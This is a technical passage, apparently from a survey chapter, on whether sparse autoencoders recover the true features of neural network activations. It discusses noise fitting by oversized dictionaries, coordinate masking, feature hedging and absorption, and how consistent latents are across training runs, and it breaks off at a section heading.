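SAEs can also agree because they started from the same initial values. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on two different collections of text, using the same seed for both. The atoms' cosine similarity averaged 0.8 across the whole dictionary, and their order matched almost perfectly. But the late latents had barely moved from their initial values, which were identical because of the shared seed.

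Agreement between runs therefore supports a constraint only to the extent that the constraint and the starting point did not force it. The collage test is better evidence for archetypal SAEs than their agreement of 0.93, because building atoms from data does not guarantee that a latent will track one object. Researchers can also train on synthetic data that break the constraint's assumption, for example with factors that never appear alone. If the runs agree just as closely on those data but miss the known factors, the constraint is producing the agreement.

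## Dictionaries that fit noise better than the true one

Structural assumptions help choose among decompositions that fit the data equally well. But when the data contain noise, the true dictionary may not be among the best-fitting ones, because a larger dictionary can also fit some of the noise. Noise here means variation that no shared factor causes, so the noise in one coordinate of x carries no information about the noise in another. A factor usually changes many coordinates together.

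### Two kinds of overfitting

The familiar kind comes from having too few samples. A dictionary with as many atoms as training vectors can store each vector as an atom and reconstruct the training set perfectly, but it will do badly on new vectors. More data cures this. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, use a bound on the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data. For m̂ learned atoms and N samples, the gap is at most of order

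√(n·m̂·log N / N)

so a dictionary twice as large needs roughly twice as many samples. SAE researchers usually have plenty. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. That is about 160 activation vectors for every number in the dictionary.

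The other kind comes from the objective, and more data does not remove it, because the algorithm computes a new code for each new vector and that code can fit the vector's noise. For example, Keshtkaran and Pandarinath (2019), in *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data*, generated 40-dimensional data from five factors, added noise with variance 1 in each dimension, and trained a linear autoencoder with unrestricted capacity. It learned to copy its input to its output, so its reconstruction error was low even on held-out vectors, but the output contained all of the noise.

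The squared distance from such a copy to the noise-free vector averages 40. Projecting each vector onto the five true directions would reduce this to 5 but raise the reconstruction error from 0 to 35. Reconstruction error therefore ranks the worse solution higher, on new data as well as old. In *Noise2Self*, Batson and Royer (2019) note the same problem in principal component analysis, where adding components always improves the fit, even on held-out samples. An SAE's explained variance on unseen text can therefore reveal overfitting to the sample, but not this second kind of noise fitting.

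### How an oversized dictionary wins

Limiting the number of active atoms prevents an SAE from copying its input. But Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hiding Data Helps* that a large enough dictionary can still score better than the true one by fitting noise. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and the best possible code for every vector with at most k active atoms.

Suppose n = 100, k = 5 and s² = 0.01, so the squared length of the noise averages 1. Even the true dictionary fits a little of this noise, because least squares adjusts the strengths of the five correct atoms to the noise as well as the signal. These atoms span five of the 100 dimensions, so on average the fit removes 0.05 of the noise's squared length and leaves 0.95. A fit with ten atoms leaves 0.90.

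These figures are for atoms fixed in advance, and an algorithm that chooses atoms after seeing the vector can remove more. If the dictionary has 200 random atoms, the best of the 195 inactive ones typically removes more than 0.08 by itself.

The proof starts from this advantage of 2k atoms over k. After the best fit with k true atoms, most of the noise remains, because k is small compared with n. The theorem assumes that the true atoms cover all directions fairly evenly, so even k more atoms picked at random capture about k/n of what remains. The extra k atoms therefore lower the average error by at least order ks².

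An oversized dictionary can get the same advantage without activating more atoms, because the sparsity limit restricts only the number of active atoms. Any 2k true atoms can be divided into k pairs, and a single atom can store the weighted sum of a pair. The proof covers the plane spanned by each pair of true atoms with a fine grid and makes every grid point an atom. A code can then use k of these atoms to approximate any relevant combination of 2k true ones, and a fine enough grid keeps the rounding error below the gain.

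The resulting dictionary has a lower error than the true one by an amount of order ks², with the same number of active atoms. In the example, its error can approach 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the true dictionary with the correct atoms. The grid can also avoid the true atoms, so the resulting dictionary need not contain any of them exactly. A stronger signal does not remove the advantage, because it comes entirely from fitting the noise.

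### How much the theorem proves

For codes of bounded length, the dictionary in the proof has on the order of m²n atoms, which is 4 million for m = 200 and n = 100. For a 768-dimensional layer with only 1,000 factors, it is 768 million, more than 20 times the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. A stronger signal also requires a larger dictionary, because the grid must cover longer vectors at the same spacing.

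The construction uses more atoms than it needs. A code can scale an atom to any length, so each plane needs only a set of directions, not a whole grid. This lowers the number of atoms to order m²√n, or about 28 million for the same 1,000 factors. That is close to the size of the largest SAEs, but these estimates leave out constant factors, so the true requirement could be many times higher.

The theorem also doesn't show that optimizing the objective rules out the true atoms. Adding them to the oversized dictionary could not make its fit worse. The lower bound on the squared distance between the true atoms and their nearest learned counterparts is also small, only of order s². For atoms of length 1, a squared distance of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. The winning dictionary could therefore contain a close copy of every true atom among millions of blends, but an analyst could not identify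 the copies from the quality of the fit.

### Dictionaries only a few times too large

The proof does not cover a dictionary twice the true size, for example, but a short calculation shows how such a dictionary can fit noise. Suppose a factor has strength z whenever it is active, and the dictionary has two atoms for it, tilted slightly to opposite sides of the true atom. Noise pushes each vector towards one side or the other, and the code can use the atom on that side. The best tilt, about 0.8s/z radians, removes 64% of the noise in the direction of the tilt, in addition to the noise the true atom would remove.

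In the example, five active factors with strength 0.45 each would give a tilt of about 10 degrees, and the error would fall from 0.95 to about 0.92. Unlimited data would not change this. A simple encoder such as a TopK SAE can select the atom on the correct side, because that atom has the larger inner product with x.

Each tilted atom has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true one, so a lenient matching procedure would count the factor as recovered. But noise alone determines which of the two latents is active, so any labels that give them different meanings are wrong.

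Chidambaram and colleagues tested moderately oversized dictionaries on synthetic data. They generated each vector from five of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with a code of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, which made the noise about as long as the signal. They trained dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 atoms on 1,000 vectors and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time, choosing the one most aligned with what remains of the vector.

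They started each dictionary from a separate set of data vectors, then measured the average distance from each true atom to its nearest learned atom. Training increased this distance for every dictionary larger than 200 atoms. After training, the distance was smallest at 400 atoms and grew as the dictionary got larger. In other runs, they started from the true atoms plus some data vectors as spares, and training again moved the oversized dictionaries away from the true atoms. This second result suggests that the objective is misleading, because those runs already had the true atoms at the start and didn't need to find them.

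The problem depended on the noise level as well as the dictionary's size. When Chidambaram and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, even the 1,000-atom dictionary recovered the true atoms almost perfectly.

However, the experiments don't separate the two kinds of overfitting. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions has 100,000 entries, as many numbers as the whole training set contains. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the small sample, whereas the theorem concerns unlimited data. Training on fresh vectors at every step would show how much damage remains.

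### When extra atoms help

Without noise, the true dictionary has zero error, so no larger dictionary can have a lower one. Extra atoms can still be useful in this case, even though they weaken the guarantees that sparsity provides. Sulam and colleagues generated noiseless data from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 samples. Up to a certain size, larger dictionaries had a lower error on new data and recovered the true atoms better. Past that size, they fitted the training data perfectly, but their error on new data rose. Larger training sets reduced this error and improved recovery.

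A larger dictionary probably helps because it is easier to train. With a dictionary of exactly the right size, training can get stuck before it finds every atom, while a larger one starts with more guesses, some of them close to true atoms. But good starting guesses can't be the whole explanation, because recovery got worse when Sulam and colleagues retrained from only the starting positions of the atoms they had selected as successful.

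They selected those atoms by how often the codes used them. In a dictionary of 100 atoms trained on 500 samples, each atom ended up either very close to a true one or far from all of them, and the close ones were generally used much more often. Keeping the 70 most used atoms gave better recovery than training with 70 from the start. This requires knowing the true number of atoms, but it may be possible to infer that number from the data, because the usage of the least-used atom dropped sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than 70 atoms.

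When Sulam and colleagues added noise to the training data, the advantage of a larger dictionary shrank smoothly, both before and after pruning. Pruning by usage would also fail to detect a tilted pair of atoms, because noise divides the factor's use about equally between them, so neither is rarely used.

### Scoring the dictionary on hidden coordinates

Chidambaram and colleagues propose masking as a remedy. They hide some coordinates of x, infer the code ẑ from the visible ones, and score the reconstruction Âẑ only on the hidden ones. Fitting noise in the visible coordinates doesn't improve this score, because that noise is unrelated to the noise in the hidden ones.

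Batson and Royer prove a general version of this. If the noise averages zero and is independent between the visible and hidden coordinates, then any prediction x̂ made from the visible ones satisfies, on the hidden coordinates,

average of ‖x̂ − x‖² = average of ‖x̂ − Az‖² + (number of hidden coordinates)·s²

The last term is the same for every dictionary, so the dictionary with the lowest masked error also best predicts the noise-free data.

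If ten of the 100 coordinates in the example are hidden, their noise adds 0.1 to the error of any dictionary. With random atoms, fitting the five correct atoms to the 90 visible coordinates gives a total error of about 0.106 on the hidden coordinates, and adding five unnecessary atoms raises it to about 0.113. Without masking, the ten-atom fit had the lower error, 0.90 against 0.95. Masking also penalises the tilted pairs, because noise in the visible coordinates determines which atom the code uses, and the tilt then worsens the prediction of the hidden coordinates.

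Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the masked error of the true dictionary approaches the lowest possible masked error as the factors' strengths grow relative to the noise. The proof assumes data with exactly k active factors, Gaussian strengths and Gaussian noise, and codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit. But under the ordinary objective, the true dictionary's error can stay above the minimum by an amount of order ks² at any signal strength. The guarantee for masked error does not rule out a different dictionary scoring equally well in the limit.

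It also requires the visible parts of the atoms to meet the coherence condition for unique codes. SAEs with dozens of active latents don't meet this condition, and neither do the paper's experiments. The closest pair among 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.4, so the condition allows only one active atom, but the experiments use five.

Masking nevertheless worked well in the experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues hid ten randomly chosen coordinates at each step and compared the results with ordinary training:

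- Starting from data vectors, masked training brought the dictionary closer to the true atoms at every size except 1,000, where it had as many atoms as training samples.
- Starting from the true atoms, the final error stayed nearly constant as the dictionary grew.
- Masking also gave better recovery on larger problems, up to 500 true atoms in 250 dimensions, although its own error increased with the size of the problem.
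- At the lowest noise level, the two methods performed almost equally, so masking had no visible cost there.

### Masking on neural activations

Neuroscientists have used masking on brain recordings. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath used a recurrent network to infer neurons' underlying firing rates from their spikes. They first trained 200 versions with different settings on 50 simulated neurons whose true rates they knew. Some versions had very low error on held-out trials but had merely passed the spikes through and inferred the rates very badly. When the network saw 70% of the entries at each training step and learned only from its errors on the other 30%, the held-out error became a reliable guide to the accuracy of the inferred rates.

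They then applied the method to recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. Since nobody knows the true rates there, they tested how well the inferred rates predicted the speed and direction of the monkey's hand. Masking made it possible to tune the network automatically, and the tuned networks kept most of their accuracy with a tenth of the trials. Networks with fixed settings did much worse on small samples. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of masking from the benefit of tuning.

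Keshtkaran and Pandarinath warn that masking can cause underfitting when there are few observed dimensions compared with the true number of factors. Overcomplete dictionaries have more factors than observed dimensions by definition, so this warning applies to them. Sparsity may compensate, since each vector has only a few active factors to identify, but hiding coordinates still leaves less information for identifying them.

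No one appears to have published an SAE for language-model activations that uses this kind of masking. The nearest method, by Narayanaswamy and colleagues, masks words instead. They replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, ran the language model on the altered text, and trained a Matryoshka SAE on the resulting activations. The SAE still receives and reconstructs the whole activation vector, so it can fit noise as easily as it could without the masking.

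Masking was meant to reduce feature absorption by breaking up words that usually occur together. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, masking raised the score at an L0 of 20 from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2. Explained variance fell slightly in both cases. The benefit was not consistent, since masking lowered Gemma's score from 99.0 to 97.3 at an L0 of 80. These results concern which factors occur together in the data, which is a separate problem from noise.

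Researchers who mask coordinates of a language model's activations would also have to decide what counts as noise. A network normally computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, so there is no measurement error to remove. The part an SAE fails to reconstruct may contain many weak factors, each spread over many coordinates. The visible coordinates would then help predict the hidden ones, and masked training would reward a dictionary for fitting this remainder. That is reasonable if the aim is to find every shared factor, but it would not keep the dictionary small or limit it to the strongest factors.

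Masked training also cannot learn the atom for a real factor that affects only one coordinate, such as a single neuron. The other coordinates contain no information about the factor, so it looks exactly like independent noise.

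## Wrong solutions that arise without noise

Oversized dictionaries can score better than the true one by fitting noise, but a wrong dictionary can also score better when every data vector is an exact sum of true atoms. This happens when an SAE cannot represent every active factor, or when merging factors makes the code sparser.

### Too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso generated noiseless data from 50 perpendicular factors in 100 dimensions. The factors were randomly correlated, and each input contained 11 of them on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every factor. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several factors. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

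The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. The objective therefore causes the wrong solution, since better training would only move the SAE further from the true dictionary.

A small example shows why mixing pays. Suppose "French" and "poetry" have perpendicular atoms and strength 1. Each appears alone in 20% of inputs, both appear in 10%, and the SAE can use one latent per input. With the true atoms, it misses a factor whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.10. If each atom tilts towards the other by an angle θ, the error becomes

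0.4·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term comes from inputs with one factor and the second from inputs with both. The error is lowest, at 0.076, when the tilt is about 13 degrees. A small tilt adds error in proportion to θ² but removes error in proportion to θ, so some tilt always lowers the total.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same comparison to prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum if some inputs have more than k active factors, so starting training there doesn't help. In an experiment with five factors and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the true dictionary, and training moved it away. The theorem also applies to TopK SAEs whose k equals the true average L0, because some inputs will have more than k active factors. BatchTopK can give those inputs more latents.

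At an L0 of 18, however, the true dictionary has no error, so no other dictionary can do better. A wrong solution can arise only if another dictionary ties with the true one or training fails to find the true one.

Another experiment gradually raised the L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11. Many latents stayed wrong even though the true dictionary now fitted best, so the errors clearly came from training. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 didn't cause this problem, so it seems safer to start too high.

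### Searching for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network. But if many atoms contain a piece of the same factor, they resemble one another. For example, two otherwise perpendicular atoms of length 1 that each have a component of 0.2 along a third factor have a cosine similarity of 0.04. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms and looking for the L0 that minimises this average. On the synthetic data, the minimum was at 11. It stayed near 11 when they put the 50 factors into 40 dimensions, which makes the true dictionary overcomplete.

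They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 5, the average similarity rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that tests whether a classifier can detect labelled concepts from a few latents. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so many may be too sparse.

The measure is better at showing that an L0 is too low than at finding the best one. Gemma's curve had a long, nearly flat stretch above 200, and the agreement with the benchmark weakened at high L0. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed more factors. The argument for the measure also relies on the true atoms being nearly perpendicular, which may not hold for closely related concepts.

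### Too few latents

An SAE can have the same problem if its whole dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls it hedging when an SAE mixes factors that have no latent of their own into the latents it does have.

The simplest case studied had two perpendicular factors and one latent. When the factors were independent, the latent's atom matched the first factor exactly, and the decoder's offset contained the second factor at strength 0.2, its average strength in the data. When the second factor was more common alongside the first, the atom included a positive amount of it, and when it was less common there, a negative amount.

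As in a regression, the offset supplies the second factor's average strength when the latent is off, and the atom adds the difference when the latent is on. If the second factor is active in 20% of inputs without the first but only 10% of inputs with it, the difference is −0.1. A latent for French poetry could therefore contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". The offset probably also explains a mismatch in *Sparse but Wrong*. Its proof leaves out offsets and predicts only positive mixing, but its experiments showed negative mixing for negatively correlated factors.

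To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how much further the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. In one case, they added a single latent, which became active on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to style sheets. On Gemma 2, hedging decreased as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

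The objective causes this problem too, because a latent that represents one factor cleanly has a higher reconstruction error than one that also includes part of a correlated factor. A stronger L1 penalty helped when the factors were merely positively correlated. It didn't help when the second factor never appeared without the first, because including the second factor in the first factor's latent didn't make that latent active more often.

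### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one, as "Labrador" did from "dog". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in a Gemma 2 SAE in *A is for Absorption*. One latent was active on most words starting with S, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's atom, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

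Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Once the "starts with S" direction was removed from that latent's atom, switching it off had no significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information in place of the general "starts with S" latent, and anyone who labelled the general latent from its most active examples would miss this exception.

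The L1 penalty rewards this, as in the Labrador example, and their proof shows that it rewards partial absorption too. Let a₁ be the atom for a general factor and a₂ the atom for a specific one that never appears without it. The atoms are perpendicular, and both factors have strength 1. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both factors are present, the general latent has strength 1 − δ, and the specific latent has strength 1 and the atom a₂ + δa₁. The reconstruction is

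(1 − δ)a₁ + (a₂ + δa₁) = a₁ + a₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as absorption becomes more complete. In the proof, the specific atom can grow longer, so the penalty falls further than in the Labrador example, where the atoms had length 1.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption lets them represent two factors with one latent. Suppose 40% of inputs contain "dog" alone, 40% contain "dog" and "Labrador", and k is 1. The true atoms give an average error of 0.4. Replacing the "Labrador" atom with one halfway between "dog" and "Labrador" reduces the error to zero. In both kinds of SAE, the wrong solution comes from the objective.

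Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. In a simulation where the specific factor appeared with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's strength fell to 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases with several absorbing latents.

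Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their small inner groups prevent absorption but hedge, just as the "dog" atom did when it tilted towards "Labrador". *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds the specific factor to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two can cancel at the right weight. In a simulation with one general factor and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. But one set of weights cannot always balance every pair of factors.

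### Many optima and dead latents

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a common cause of absorption, dead latents and mixed latents. Their theory covers SAEs and related networks that reconstruct other activations, such as the output of a layer component. It assumes that the factors are independent and so rare that two almost never appear together. The loss of an SAE is then approximately

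Σⱼ wⱼ·‖aⱼ − Âσ(Waⱼ)‖²

where aⱼ is a true atom and the weight wⱼ depends on how often its factor appears alone and how strong it is. This is zero if and only if the SAE reconstructs every true atom separately. Many dictionaries can do that, including some that contain no true atom. For instance, a ReLU SAE with 2n latents can assign one to each coordinate axis and one to its opposite, and then copy any input.

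The objective causes the wrong solution in that example, but the problem is less severe for sparse SAEs than the theorem suggests, because the theorem's loss includes only reconstruction. If each input contains one factor and the SAE can use only one latent, zero error requires an atom along every true direction. The paper's benchmark results are consistent with this. With 1,000 factors in 768 dimensions and about ten active at a time, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 2,787 recovered none of the factors, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 54 recovered 85%.

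Tang and colleagues also show how training can get stuck. Suppose two perpendicular factors are equally common. One latent responds to both, with the atom (0.5, 0.5), and the other is dead. The loss is 1, compared with 0 for the correct solution. Changing only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss, and neither does changing only the encoder, as long as the same latents respond to the same factors. They call this a partial minimum and prove that such points exist for a wide range of mixed activation patterns. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together might reduce the loss. That doesn't work in this example, because no setting of the first latent gets the loss below 1 while the second stays dead, and a dead latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

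The problem here comes from training, and resetting the dead latents can help. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, an SAE with 131,072 latents reached a lower loss when researchers reset its dead latents towards poorly reconstructed inputs.

Their account of absorption is less convincing. They show that if one latent can respond to all breeds of dog, an SAE can instead have one latent for a single breed and another for the rest. They treat this as a partial minimum where training gets stuck. But *A is for Absorption* shows that absorption can lower the full objective, and when it does, escaping partial minima would not prevent it.

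The remedy they test, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that keeps some latents close to directions the researcher already knows. On the benchmark, anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. They also tried it on CLIP, a network that represents images and text, using the average activations of 30 image classes as anchors. The share of class averages with a close match among the SAE's latents rose from 0% to 24%. This shows that anchoring moves latents towards class averages, but it doesn't show that CLIP uses those averages as its factors.

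### When an SAE can recover everything

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers every factor and its strength. They study noiseless data and SAEs without offsets whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. The true dictionary is then optimal and gives the correct codes if:

- the factors are so rare that an input almost never contains two of them;
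- no two true atoms have a positive inner product;
- there are at least as many latents as factors.

If the number of latents equals the number of factors, this optimum is unique up to order.

The second condition is very restrictive. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can have no positive inner product between any two of them, so a 768-dimensional layer could have no more than 1,536 factors. Researchers who train SAEs with 24,576 latents assume that there may be many more.

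If several factors are active together, even the true dictionary can give wrong codes. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the data vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second factor, which is the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. The layer itself has lost the information, so the error doesn't come from the objective or the training. In the triangle of atoms at 120 degrees, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the code (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error comes from the encoder, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would at least reconstruct the vector exactly.

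Cui and colleagues trace part of the problem to the objective, which measures the error in the data, ‖A(z − ẑ)‖², rather than the error in the code, ‖z − ẑ‖². They propose weighting each dimension's reconstruction error, with lower weights where many factors overlap. Because A is unknown, they use variance as a rough guide, giving higher weights to dimensions that vary more. On synthetic data with 200 factors in 20 dimensions, the weighting reduced the error in the codes when the factors were not very sparse, while reconstruction stayed about the same.

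On Pythia-160M, they measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description of it. Weighting raised the average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. This is evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but not that they recovered the factors. No weighting can detect code errors that cancel exactly in the data, such as the 0.8 missing from each of the two opposite factors above.

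## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is trained again

Nobody can compare a real network's SAE with the true dictionary, but anyone can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed and compare the two. The definition of identifiability that Nelson and colleagues use requires any two runs, given unlimited data, to produce dictionaries Â and Â′ and codes ẑ and ẑ′ such that

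‖Â − Â′Pᵀ‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖ẑ − Pẑ′‖ ≤ ε₂

for almost every input. The matrix P reorders the atoms and may flip their signs, and the closer ε₁ and ε₂ are to zero, the better the agreement. The first condition concerns the concepts in the dictionary. The second concerns which of those concepts are active on a particular input, and two runs can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

If every training run found the true factors, the runs would agree with each other. But runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary if the training objective favours it.

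### How many latents find a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Every run used the same text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They then paired latents one-to-one across runs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the atoms and once using the rows of the encoder matrix. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

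By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so the exact cutoff matters less than it might seem.

The share of latents without a counterpart in another run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained, but that is an extrapolation from nine runs.

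Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict the latent's activity with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions. Still, a list of a model's concepts from one SAE will miss some that a second SAE would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, but that nobody should treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

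The overlap fell as the number of latents or k grew, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap between runs than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, and suspect that TopK makes this worse because its latents switch on and off abruptly.

### Why another study finds more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement between training runs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the atoms of two runs one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2.

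Part of the gap comes from the measure. Mediocre matches still add to an average, whereas Paulo and Belrose's rule excludes them and also requires the encoders to agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for the same SAEs: the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's rule. The third can never exceed the second. But the measure can't explain the whole gap. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so a count with a cutoff would probably also have been well above 42%.

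The SAEs differed too. Song and colleagues used 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose, and trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer of the network adds to) instead of a feedforward layer's output. They also picked the setting with the highest agreement for each type of SAE, which for TopK on Pythia was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer latents and a smaller k both raise the overlap, so the 0.82 is closer to the best available figure than to a typical one.

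A small k is also risky because separate runs could learn the same mixtures of factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such mixtures in SAEs whose L0 was too low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that features can be consistent without being faithful to the model.

Agreement also varies with how common a latent is. In the same Pythia runs, the rarest matched latents had an average cosine of 0.51 and the most common 0.96. Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 800 synthetic factors in ten groups, the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In an SAE with only 80 latents, a group twice as common as another got about 2.5 times as many latents. Rare groups therefore had far fewer latents than factors, so different runs could cover different factors.

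In another of their simulations, the SAE had 160 latents for 80 factors. The factors' true directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the learned directions matched to them, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The runs had found nearly the same factors but used the extra latents differently. Low overall agreement is therefore weaker evidence of missing factors when the SAE has more latents than it needs.

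The two studies contradict each other on L1 SAEs. Song and colleagues' L1 SAE had the lowest agreement of the seven types they tested on Pythia, at 0.47. Many of its latents were dead or almost never active, and such latents had cosines near zero. On a synthetic problem with 16 factors in eight dimensions, the L1 SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.63 with the true ones, compared with 0.97 for TopK. Sixteen random atoms would average about 0.6, so the L1 SAE had learned almost nothing about the dictionary.

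### Which latents reappear

Results from a larger experiment agree with Paulo and Belrose's on L1. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on one layer of GPT-2. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own atom. Several latents may match the same atom, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly identical results.

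On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few latents were near that average. About half the latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About a tenth, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5%.

They measured the same shares for other kinds of SAE:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
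| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

L1 was more stable than TopK even at similar explained variance, but it needed almost three times as many active latents to reach that level. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents and a slightly larger number of active latents, so good reconstruction does not require as much instability as TopK produces. Song and colleagues found the opposite result for L1, probably more because of the dead latents in their runs than because of the penalty.

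Stable latents were also active more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues then had a language model describe what activates each latent. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents activated on words beginning with "Tor" or "Tro", and typical stable ones on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

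Gerasimov and colleagues measured the latents' effect on the model by setting some of them to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents activate less often and more weakly. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Unstable latents therefore matter little on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on the few inputs where a rare latent is active.

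SAE training might make some latents reappear regardless of the data. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that reappeared fell sharply, so most of the stability in the trained model comes from what GPT-2 has learned. Scores for automatic descriptions were not a reliable way to tell the two networks' latents apart, because latents from the random network could also score high.

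All 96 runs used the activations in the same order, as Paulo and Belrose's did, and runs with different orders might agree less. Shared initial weights are a more serious problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Matches between those SAEs may therefore partly reflect their common starting point.

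### Predicting stability from one run

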